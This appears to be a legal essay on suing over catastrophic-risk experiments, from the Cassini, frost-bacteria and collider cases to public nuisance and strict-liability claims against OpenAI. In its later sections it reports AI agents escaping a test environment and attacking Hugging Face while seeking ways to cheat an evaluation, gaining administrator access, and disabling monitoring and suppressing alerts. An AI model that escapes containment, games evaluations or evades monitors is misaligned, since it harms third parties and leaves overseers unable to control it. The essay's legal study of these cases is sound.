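It was also a plaintiff in the best-documented of these cases, *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. NASA was about to launch the Cassini probe to Saturn with 72.3 pounds of plutonium aboard. The plaintiffs feared an accident at launch, or in 1999, when the probe would swing back past Earth to gain speed and might hit the atmosphere. NASA put the chance of cancer deaths from a launch-pad accident at 1 in 100,000, and from an accidental re-entry at 1 in a million. The plaintiffs gave no estimate of their own, but they called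 NASA's figures guesswork and pointed out how badly it had underestimated the risk to *Challenger*. This was a fair point, because before that accident NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while some of its engineers had put it at 1 in 100.

Judge David Ezra refused to delay the launch. NASA had written two impact statements that covered accidents, health effects and solar power, and he held that a court may not "second guess the expertise of the federal agency". He considered the plaintiffs' criticisms conjecture, because they mostly concerned other missions. He also faulted them for suing six days before the launch, although NASA had finished its studies in August.

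Ezra then weighed the harms. Each day's delay would cost NASA $1 million and the Air Force up to $100,000, and a fuelled rocket might leak while it waited. The plaintiffs wanted ten days, which would cost about $11 million. Even if that delay would have removed the danger altogether, at odds of 1 in 100,000 the accident would have to do $1.1 trillion of damage to justify it. If NASA underestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand, as its managers may have done with the shuttle, the damage needed falls to $1.1 billion. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how far to trust NASA's estimate, which Ezra thought was not for him to decide.

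While the judge was considering the Cassini case, a grand jury indicted a company that had supplied substandard parts for the rocket and the probe. The plaintiffs asked him to reconsider his ruling, and he refused a few days after issuing it, because NASA had known about the problem for two years and had tested or replaced the parts. But he wrote that without such proof "this would be a different case". He was far more interested in specific evidence about this rocket than in NASA's general record. Cassini launched on 15 October 1997, passed Earth safely and orbited Saturn until 2017.

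### The frost bacteria

Some common bacteria help ice form on leaves. In 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, for permission to spray crops with bacteria they had altered not to do this. They hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural kind and protect the plants from frost. The university needed the agency's permission because it took NIH money for genetic research. The spraying would have been the first NIH-approved deliberate release of engineered organisms to go ahead.

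The fear was that the bacteria would spread beyond the field and upset ecosystems or even the weather. Members of NIH's advisory committee asked about rainfall, and their first vote was seven to five in favour, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved the test unanimously. Nobody calculated a probability, though a congressional report described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk". An NIH reviewer wrote that very few live bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival.

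Three public interest groups and two individuals sued under NEPA in September 1983. On 18 May 1984, a week before spraying was due to start in the Berkeley test, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the test and barred NIH from approving any other release (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1984). On appeal, Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the Berkeley test (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985).

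Wright's reasoning relied on very little biology. In 1976 NIH had written an impact statement on genetic research that listed the escape of altered organisms as a hazard and warned that stopping the experiments later would not stop the spread. When NIH reviewed an application for an actual release, its entire discussion of the subject was one sentence, taken almost verbatim from the scientists' application. The sentence stated that few bacteria would escape but did not address what those few might do. Wright held that NIH also could not simply declare the effects unknown, because the regulations treated a high degree of uncertainty as a reason for fuller study.

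The university objected that NEPA does not bind it. Wright answered that the experiment was unlawful without a valid federal approval, so a court could stop it. He also treated the missing assessment as a serious and irreparable injury, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that the bacteria would probably hurt anybody.

The victory was narrow because the court cancelled the wider ban on NIH approvals, which resembled a moratorium, and asked only for a proper assessment of the one test. When the plaintiffs later tried to use the case against private firms, another judge noted that those firms followed NIH's rules only voluntarily, as the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, reported. The Environmental Protection Agency began licensing such tests under pesticide law, and a judge upheld one of its permits in March 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on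 Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Lindow's team finally planted its treated potatoes in April 1987, and no ecological damage followed.

The same suit would be harder to win today. *Winter*, the sonar case, requires a plaintiff to show likely irreparable harm. In *Monsanto v Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court held that a breach of NEPA does not by itself entitle anyone to an injunction. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' decisions about how much to study.

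### The collider in two countries

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border, in which the European physics organisation CERN smashes particles together. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They said it might destroy the Earth by creating a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, a "strangelet" that would convert all ordinary matter into more of itself, or a magnetic monopole that would start another runaway reaction. They gave no probability for any of these. CERN's safety group had concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns".

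CERN's side relied on both theory and observation. Stephen Hawking's work predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Even if he was wrong, cosmic rays have been hitting the atmosphere at higher energies for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay inside it. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop the fast ones, and these stars still exist.

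The American judges never reached this argument. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered whether the collider was a major federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, less than 10%, and had no vote on CERN's council. She held that NEPA did not apply and dismissed the case, reasoning that made the court's jurisdiction over a claim of global catastrophe depend on the American share of the budget.

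The appeals court affirmed in 2010 on a different ground, holding that Wagner lacked standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and not a credible threat. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the ruling. An order against the US government would not have stopped CERN anyway. By then the collider was running. It had broken down after nine days in September 2008, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), but had reached half its full energy by September 2010, according to Zyga's *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010). It has since run at nearly full energy for years.

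Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed how much danger the law should tolerate. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, wanted the German government, a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy. She relied on the constitutional right to life, which obliges the state to protect people as well as not to kill them. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) stated that the greater the danger to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Scientists must be able to rule out, for practical purposes, that a research project will cause harm on an apocalyptic scale. If experts cannot fully rule out a comprehensible route to such a disaster, the state must take precautions and withdraw from the project if it is taking part.

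This goes further than Justice Ryan did in the *Wilsonville* landfill case, and it would help an American plaintiff. The woman still lost, because the court first required a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. Parts of hers depended on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that she herself said nobody had published or worked out. She could not make up for this by demanding that the government disprove her warning, or by pointing to the size of the feared harm. Otherwise, the judges wrote, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. They contrasted her case with earlier ones about nuclear power, where everyone agreed that radioactivity kills and the dispute was over whether engineers could contain it.

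The German test is a credible way to screen out far-fetched claims. A court applying it would dismiss the atto-quasar but would have to consider a claim whose mechanism appears in the scientific literature. That claim would still face an obstacle, because the court leaves the weighing of scientific opinion to the government and checks only that officials did it responsibly.

### Judging the experts instead of the physics

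No court in these cases felt able to decide who was right about the science. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argues that judges do not have to. He thinks ordinary injunction analysis "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. He says a judge who cannot check a calculation about black holes can still examine whether the people who made it stand to gain from the experiment, whether they or their field have been wrong about similar questions, and how carefully they analysed the risk.

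Courts routinely examine the interests and reasoning of expert witnesses, and Johnson found plenty to examine in the collider case. CERN had commissioned the safety report on its own machine, and most physicists qualified to review the report wanted to see the collider's results. Physicists' reasons for believing the collider was safe had also changed. In 1999 they said that colliders had far too little energy to make black holes. New theories then suggested that this one might make them, and CERN's 2003 report relied heavily on Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate. The argument based on dense stars came in 2008.

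Past errors matter because a safety estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues made this point about the collider. Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, and in that case the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then roughly

(1/1,000 × 1/10,000) + 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10 million,

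about a hundred times higher than the report says. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, and a judge can learn something about that without a physics degree.

Opponents think this would let people with very little evidence delay valuable work. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* called the collider suit an attempted "judicial veto" of research, and noted that some of the same plaintiffs had made much the same claims about an earlier American collider. The foundation campaigns against such suits, but its objection has merit. Almost every expert has a stake in their field, and experts in every field have made mistakes, so a lawyer could raise Johnson's first two questions about any new experiment. A delay can be very expensive. The questions also help a judge decide when to distrust a safety estimate, but not what number to use instead.

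The track record also counts against plaintiffs, since all the experiments in these cases eventually went ahead and none caused the feared disaster. But this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each of five experiments had carried a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, which most people would consider outrageous for the larger ones, there would still have been a 99.5% chance that none of them caused one.

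Johnson's third question, about the quality of the analysis, is the most useful because some projects pass it. The 2008 collider report does quite well because it did not rely on a single theory. The AEC's statement on Amchitka does badly because the AEC left out the government's own dissenting scientists. The delay can also be short, since a judge who finds the analysis poor could order an independent review with a deadline and stop the experiment only until the review is finished. The case for such an order is strongest when the plaintiff can also describe a coherent mechanism for the harm, as the German court required.

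### Why the Berkeley suit succeeded

Wright's approach in *Heckler* was close to Johnson's method, though he decided the case more than twenty years earlier. He found that the agency had named a hazard, forgotten about it, and then copied its reassurance from the people proposing the test. He did not ask whether the bacteria were dangerous. In the Cassini case, NASA had written at length about the accidents the plaintiffs feared, which was enough under NEPA even if it had misjudged their probability. The collider plaintiffs could not challenge the quality of a federal study because the government had no duty to write one.

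The Berkeley plaintiffs in *Heckler* won with evidence no stronger than that of the Amchitka plaintiffs, who lost. The Amchitka plaintiffs had senior officials and government geologists on their side, and the appeals court and three Supreme Court justices thought that the AEC might have broken the law. The Berkeley plaintiffs had a congressional report and a gap in some committee minutes. But they sued eight months before the spraying, which could be delayed a season without risk to national security or a fuelled rocket. Their request was also easy for a judge to grant, because they wanted NIH to finish an assessment it had barely begun.

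## Public nuisance

The Berkeley plaintiffs could stop an experiment because a federal agency had to approve it. A private AI company needs no such approval to test a model in its own data centre, so its opponents need another cause of action. Two attorneys general have turned to public nuisance. California relies on it in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI, as the Florida Department of Legal Affairs did in June.

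Public nuisance dates back to medieval England, where blocking the king's highway was a crime against the Crown. American prosecutors can still charge some nuisances as crimes. Officials later brought civil suits too, mostly over local and visible problems such as brothels, stagnant ponds and smoke. Since the 1990s they have also sued the makers of tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids. Judges disagree about whether public nuisance covers such products, and their reasons matter for AI.

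### What makes a nuisance public

The usual American definition is in section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1979. A public nuisance is "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". Three circumstances may make an interference unreasonable:

- The conduct significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience.
- A statute or regulation forbids the conduct.
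- The conduct is continuing or has long-lasting effects, and the person responsible knows, or has reason to know, that it significantly affects the public right.

California defined nuisance in its Civil Code in 1872. Under section 3479, a nuisance is anything "injurious to health", offensive to the senses or obstructive to the free use of property, if it interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. This definition is broad enough to cover almost any large danger. The state's supreme court narrowed it in *People ex rel. Gallo v Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, by requiring the interference to be both substantial and unreasonable. A judge therefore has to weigh the harm against the social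 value of the conduct.

A private nuisance interferes with someone's use of their own land. If the smell from a pig farm makes one neighbour's garden unusable, she has a private claim. If the farm's waste also fouls the river that a town drinks from, the farmer has created a public nuisance. The *Wilsonville* landfill was both a private and a public nuisance.

Product liability compensates people injured by a defective product. A child with lead poisoning could sue a paint company, but she would have to prove her injury and, usually, which company made the paint on her wall. A city suing over the same paint as a public nuisance wants it removed before more children swallow it, which is much closer to what people who fear a catastrophe want from the law.

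### Private plaintiffs, public officials and abatement

Most private citizens cannot sue over a public nuisance. Suppose a company digs a trench across a public road and leaves it open. Thousands of drivers lose ten minutes each, but none can sue, because they all suffered the same inconvenience. A cyclist who falls into the trench can sue because she suffered a different kind of harm. Lawyers call this the special-injury rule. Section 3493 of the California Civil Code (2009 edition), for example, allows a private suit only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to the plaintiff. The rule protects defendants from thousands of small suits over the same nuisance.

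The special injury rule also rules out most private suits over a catastrophe, because if a danger threatens everybody equally, nobody has a special injury until the disaster happens. Hugging Face could probably satisfy the rule because of the July 2026 attack, but somebody who merely uses the internet and worries about the next attack could not.

An attorney general does not need to show a special injury because he represents the public whose right is at stake. Under the California Code of Civil Procedure (2010 edition), district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys may also bring such suits in the name of the people. California's attorney general has had this power since at least *People v Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company* (1884), in which he sued a hydraulic mining company whose debris was clogging rivers near Sacramento. Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which Bonta cites in his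 complaint, lets any public officer with legal authority abate a public nuisance.

When a court orders a defendant to pay for abatement, the money must be spent on removing the hazard, whereas damages for past illness go to whoever paid the bills. Under section 3490, nobody acquires a right to obstruct the public by having done it for years. Section 3482 protects conduct that a statute expressly permits, so if Congress or the state legislature authorises a particular kind of AI testing, companies could use that law as a defence.

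### The lead paint case

In 2000 Santa Clara County sued several companies that had made or sold lead paint decades earlier, and nine other California cities and counties later joined the suit. A trial judge dismissed the public nuisance claim, but an appeals court revived it in 2006. According to LexPlug's *County of Santa Clara v. Atlantic Richfield Co*, the court held that a manufacturer can create a public nuisance by knowingly promoting a product for a hazardous use, and that this wrong is separate from product liability. The court described such promotion as "far more egregious than simply producing a defective product". It required proof that each company actually knew of the hazard, whereas ordinary negligence requires only that the company should have known.

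After a trial, a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. The appeals court largely upheld the order in *People v ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). It found enough evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it poisoned children. The court saw the public right at stake as the community's interest in housing that does not poison children. No law had banned the paint when the companies sold it, but Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017) notes that the court did not require one.

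The companies blamed landlords who let old paint flake. Prosecutors replied in the People of the State of California's *Brief in Opposition* (2018) that each manufacturer had been a "substantial factor" in creating the hazard and had offered no factual basis for dividing the blame. The appeals court accepted that theory for older homes. It found too little evidence that the companies' promotions had caused anyone to use lead paint in homes built after 1950, so it told the trial judge to reduce the fund. The California Supreme Court refused to hear the companies' appeal, according to an update to Neltner's *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (2017). ConAgra (2018) then unsuccessfully petitioned the US Supreme Court, citing the rights to free speech and due process. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, nineteen years after the county sued.

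The ruling is unusually favourable to governments. Mondaq's *CA Appellate Court Upholds Most Significant Portions of $1.15B Abatement Judgment* notes that appeals courts in every other jurisdiction to consider the question had reached the opposite conclusion. Rhode Island's supreme court, for instance, overturned a verdict against paint makers in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children.

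### The opioid cases

Governments used the same theory against companies that made, shipped and sold opioid painkillers. Oklahoma was the first state to take such a case to trial. It accused Johnson & Johnson of playing down the risk of addiction in its marketing, and in 2019 a judge ordered the company to pay $465 million, his estimate of one year's cost of dealing with the crisis. (Many of these suits drew on the companies' internal papers.)

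The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in November 2021, holding that public nuisance does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. It gave three main reasons. First, the harm fell on individual patients, so the company had not violated a right that the public shares. Second, the company could not control its pills after selling them, so it could not stop people from misusing them. Third, a manufacturer might remain liable, even for products it sold generations ago, to anyone who could describe a social problem as a nuisance. The judges were more uneasy about making Johnson & Johnson pay for the whole crisis because it had supplied only about 3% of the opioids that Oklahomans took.

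Ohio's supreme court reached a similar result on narrower grounds in December 2024. Two counties had won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, and the federal appeals court hearing the case asked the state court to interpret Ohio law. The state court answered that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, even when plaintiffs want abatement instead of damages. Because the ruling depends on the wording of that statute, it has little force in other states.

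The governments did better in West Virginia. The city of Huntington and Cabell County accused three wholesale distributors of shipping about 81 million opioid pills over eight years to a county of about 100,000 people. A federal judge ruled for the distributors in 2022, partly because he thought public nuisance did not cover selling a product. In October 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit disagreed with his reading of West Virginia law and revived the case, without holding the distributors liable.

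Whether a government can use public nuisance against a seller therefore depends heavily on the state. Lawsuits about what ChatGPT says to its users resemble the opioid cases because they concern a product that people chose to use, so OpenAI can use most of the Oklahoma Supreme Court's reasoning. That reasoning fits an accident during testing much less well, because OpenAI had not sold the models that attacked Hugging Face and was running them itself.

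### People v OpenAI

Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees. He had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The main event in the complaint is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that had left OpenAI's test environment. About 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). OpenAI says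 it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it tests experimental models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also says the company failed to follow its own monitoring policies. He lists other incidents much like those in Florida's motion, and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

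The most damaging allegation is that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it is unclear which incidents that number includes. Bonta's complaint refers only to losses of control, but in remarks that CNBC reported, he described 80 incidents "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites". An agent harms the public if it enters a hospital's network, but not if it breaks a rule inside a sealed test. Bonta says he cannot separate the two kinds of incident because OpenAI refused to give him the details.

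According to Headwaters Wire, he is seeking an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties come from the Unfair Competition Law, under which he also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. The total penalties could be trivial or substantial, depending on what the judge counts as a violation.

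- One violation per incident: 80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000.
- One violation per hostile action in the July attack: 17,600 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $88 million.

Even the larger sum would not trouble a company of OpenAI's size for long, so the injunction matters far more.

Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesman, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he told the Associated Press the company had published technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. His point about other companies has some support, since the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs, who do not plead nuisance, cite reports that an Anthropic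 model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### The argument and its weak points

Bonta's nuisance claim needs four premises:

1. The public shares a right to safety that covers the computer systems on which it depends.
2. OpenAI interferes with that right unreasonably by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.
3. OpenAI causes the danger and controls its source.
4. A court can issue an order that would end the danger.

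*A public right.* OpenAI can reply that Hugging Face is a private business with its own claim for damages, and that breaking into eighty private networks wrongs each owner separately without violating a public right. The Rhode Island court reasoned this way about lead paint, holding that a public right concerns something people share, such as air, water or a road, and that many private injuries do not amount to a violation of a public right. Bonta has prepared for this objection by stressing shared systems. The complaint refers to "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions", as Barmann reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). California law also helps him. The statute requires only that a nuisance affect a "considerable number of persons", and the *ConAgra* court found a public right in the safety of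 private bedrooms. He will probably win this point in California, though the same argument might well fail in Oklahoma.

*An unreasonable interference.* Researchers have good reason to test models without safeguards, because they need to know what a model can do before deciding how to restrain it. If courts made such tests too risky for companies, the public might get models that nobody had examined properly. This justifies the testing but not inadequate monitoring. If agents can attack another company for two and a half days without anyone at OpenAI noticing, the tests are not producing the information that would justify them.

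OpenAI may also argue that it did what its competitors do, a defence that has often failed. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case about tugs that put to sea without working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may lag in adopting reasonable precautions.

Bonta will find it harder to prove knowledge. If the judge applies the *ConAgra* standard, the state must prove that OpenAI actually knew of the hazard. The phrase "ignored or missed signs" leaves this unclear, because an engineer who missed a warning, unlike one who ignored it, may only have been careless. OpenAI can argue that the *ConAgra* standard protects it, and Bonta can answer that judges devised it for companies that promote products, not for those that run dangerous operations themselves. He can also point out that *ConAgra* did not require the paint makers to know which children they would poison. He says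 that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which suggests that it knew of the general danger. For any test after July, OpenAI can hardly deny knowing that its agents may escape.

*Causation and control.* California has a far easier case than Oklahoma had, because OpenAI built the models and ran the tests itself. A company might try to blame the agents, since nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, but a California statute in force since January 2026 bars AI developers from defending themselves on the ground that their system caused the harm autonomously. Control is more awkward for both sides. Bonta wants to show that OpenAI cannot control its agents, but the legal question is whether OpenAI controls the activity that creates the danger, which it does because it can decline to run the test.

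Causation is much harder to prove when the harm is a future catastrophe, because several companies are building similar models and a disaster might come from any of them. The *Gold Run* case gives Bonta a partial answer. Many mining companies were filling the same rivers with debris, but the state supreme court upheld an order against one of them, since otherwise each polluter could escape liability by blaming the others. But stopping one mine reduced the debris. An order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to keep building similar models, which is also a weakness of Florida's motion.

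A court can end the danger from lead paint by ordering it stripped from the walls. Nobody has a comparable procedure for making an AI agent reliable, and an order to test only "safe" models would be as vague as the one Florida wants. A judge could more sensibly regulate the tests by requiring an outside expert to inspect the test environment, staff to watch the agents at all hours, and the company to report every escape to the state within a day. OpenAI would know whether it was complying, and Bonta could take much of the wording from the company's own published policies.

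Even an order to monitor would be difficult to supervise. Boone writes that in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both findings strengthen the case for a court order, but they also make an order to monitor less reassuring. A stricter judge might therefore forbid the riskiest tests until OpenAI proves that its monitoring works.

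A court could also order OpenAI to pay into a fund that helps hospitals and local governments secure their computers, much as the paint companies in *ConAgra* paid for repairs to old houses. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The Oklahoma judges would object that such an order could make OpenAI pay forever for a problem that criminals and foreign governments also cause.

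### Whether a threat is enough

A public nuisance can exist before anybody is hurt. One of the Restatement's examples is storing explosives in the middle of a city. The danger already interferes with public safety, so the city can act before anything explodes. The lead paint ruling was also partly preventive, since the fund was meant to protect children who had not yet swallowed any paint.

In the criminal case *People v Sands* (1806), however, a New York court refused to treat fifty barrels of gunpowder stored near houses in Brooklyn as automatically a nuisance, because the indictment did not allege careless storage. This distinction helps Bonta, who needs to argue only that testing a powerful model without proper containment is a nuisance, not that all such testing is.

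The danger of gunpowder was well known, though, and a court could treat the threat as real because other magazines had blown up. A plaintiff suing over a threat with no past accidents would face the obstacles that defeated the collider plaintiffs. Bonta avoids most of them because he can cite past escapes. Those escapes make further unauthorised break-ins likely, particularly since, according to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models ended on 1 October after six days.

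The incidents provide much less evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. If there have been exactly 80, none catastrophic, and each had the same independent chance *p* of becoming a catastrophe, then the probability of that record is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. The record is therefore good evidence against any risk much higher than 3.7% per incident, but it is consistent with any lower risk.

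| Chance of catastrophe per incident | Chance of 80 safe incidents so far | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 1 in 12,500 |

The range is enormous, and the true uncertainty is probably greater. The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful. Newer models are more capable, so each escape may be more dangerous than the last, but better safeguards could lower the risk.

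The evidence is also weaker for harms less like those that have already happened. An agent that can enter one company's network can plausibly enter a hospital's, and a judge could find serious injury likely without much speculation. Human extinction would require many further steps, such as agents evading every attempt to stop them, and the July attack is evidence for few of them. Bonta quotes the same warning of a "meaningful risk" that Florida uses, and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. Their inside knowledge makes their view relevant, but it is still a forecast, and the number of past break-ins does not confirm it.

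As under *Winter*, Bonta can rely on smaller harms that are likely, and needs to argue catastrophe only to justify an expensive order. Better containment would reduce the risk of some larger disasters anyway. The state could justify requiring a few more people to watch the tests by citing little more than the Hugging Face attack. A ban on testing the most capable models could cost billions of dollars, and to defend it the state would have to persuade a judge to give real weight to a disaster whose probability nobody can measure.

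## Abnormally dangerous activities

To win his nuisance case, Bonta may have to prove that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous. A person injured in such a test could avoid having to prove this by persuading a judge that testing or training these models is an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability. But nobody can use the doctrine until the harm has happened.

### From a reservoir to a six-factor test

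The doctrine comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but failed to seal them, and when the reservoir filled, water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The House of Lords held Rylands liable even though he had not been careless himself. It approved Mr Justice Blackburn's reasoning that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

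English judges have kept the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* narrow. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined it to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land. Only people with an interest in the damaged land can rely on it, which would exclude most victims of an AI agent.

American judges developed a broader rule, which they apply to blasting and stored explosives, among other things. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977, lists six factors. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, writes that most courts use this version. In paraphrase, the factors are:

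- There is a high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings.
- The harm is likely to be great.
- Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
- The activity is not a matter of common usage.
- The place is inappropriate for it.
- Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A judge weighs the six factors together and need not find all of them. All six pointed towards strict liability in *Guille v Swan* (1822), where a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd ran in after him and trampled the crops. Early balloonists could not control where they landed, however careful they were, and might have killed somebody. Few people flew, a crowded city was a bad place to do it, and the public gained little beyond entertainment.

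Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

### Why courts prefer negligence

Judges usually start by asking whether reasonable care would remove the danger, because if it would, they see no need for strict liability. The best-known example is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979 American Cyanamid, a chemical company, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a switching yard just outside Chicago, and officials evacuated the homes nearby. The railway that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million on decontamination and sued Cyanamid, which the trial judge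 held strictly liable.

Judge Posner, writing for the appeals court, reversed. Acrylonitrile does not eat through steel, so somebody must have failed to maintain or inspect the car, and the threat of a negligence suit already gives companies a reason to do both. Abnormal danger, he wrote, is "a property not of substances, but of activities". He also considered whether Cyanamid could have avoided the risk by changing the activity itself, for example by sending the car around Chicago. That would have meant a longer trip, perhaps on worse track, which could have made an accident more likely. Acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd in hazard among the 125 dangerous materials that railways carried in the largest volumes, so a ruling against this shipper would have exposed dozens of others to the same liability.

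### What strict liability does in advance

Strict liability affects behaviour before an accident because people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to do less of whatever causes it. Suppose an AI developer takes every reasonable precaution, but each training run still carries $30 million of expected harm to outsiders and would earn the developer $20 million. Under negligence, the developer goes ahead with another run because it has taken proper care and so would not be liable. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $10 million on the run and cancels it.

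Under this doctrine, no judge can order a developer to cancel the run. A developer that expects to earn $40 million from it can proceed and pay for any harm that results. Henson notes that, under the Restatement's commentary, merely carrying on an activity may be negligent if its value does not justify its risk, but the usual remedy for that is also damages. A finding that an activity is abnormally dangerous could still help a plaintiff who seeks an injunction in nuisance, because the Restatement includes such activities among the conduct that can create a nuisance.

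The incentive also weakens once the possible loss exceeds what the developer owns, as in the earlier example of the firm with $500 billion in assets.

### Whether training frontier AI qualifies

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. His best argument is that judges leave some questions about risk out of negligence cases. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects that a judge in an AI case would likewise examine whether the developer used established safety techniques, but not whether anybody should have built such a model when so little is known about controlling it.

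Posner's argument against strict liability is weaker for AI, because an AI developer can wait, whereas Cyanamid had no safer way to move its acrylonitrile. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that a developer who sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should hold back a model for six months if better tools for understanding it are on the way. Strict liability would give the developer a financial reason to wait.

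The July attack on Hugging Face is a weaker example than it first appears. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, calls it a perfect one, since OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to notice the result. But those are failures of care, like the ones that Bonta alleges. If he is right, better practice might have prevented the attack, and a judge who follows Posner would send the plaintiff back to negligence. A plaintiff seeking strict liability has to show that agents can escape even from a well-run test. OpenAI would find that awkward to deny, because saying that proper care would have worked comes close to admitting that it did not take proper care. (A plaintiff can plead both theories and let the court choose.)

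The harm must also be physical, meaning injury or property damage. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally excludes data theft and financial loss, though he thinks judges might extend it to cyberattacks with physical effects. Hugging Face might have trouble meeting this requirement, but plaintiffs would not if an agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died.

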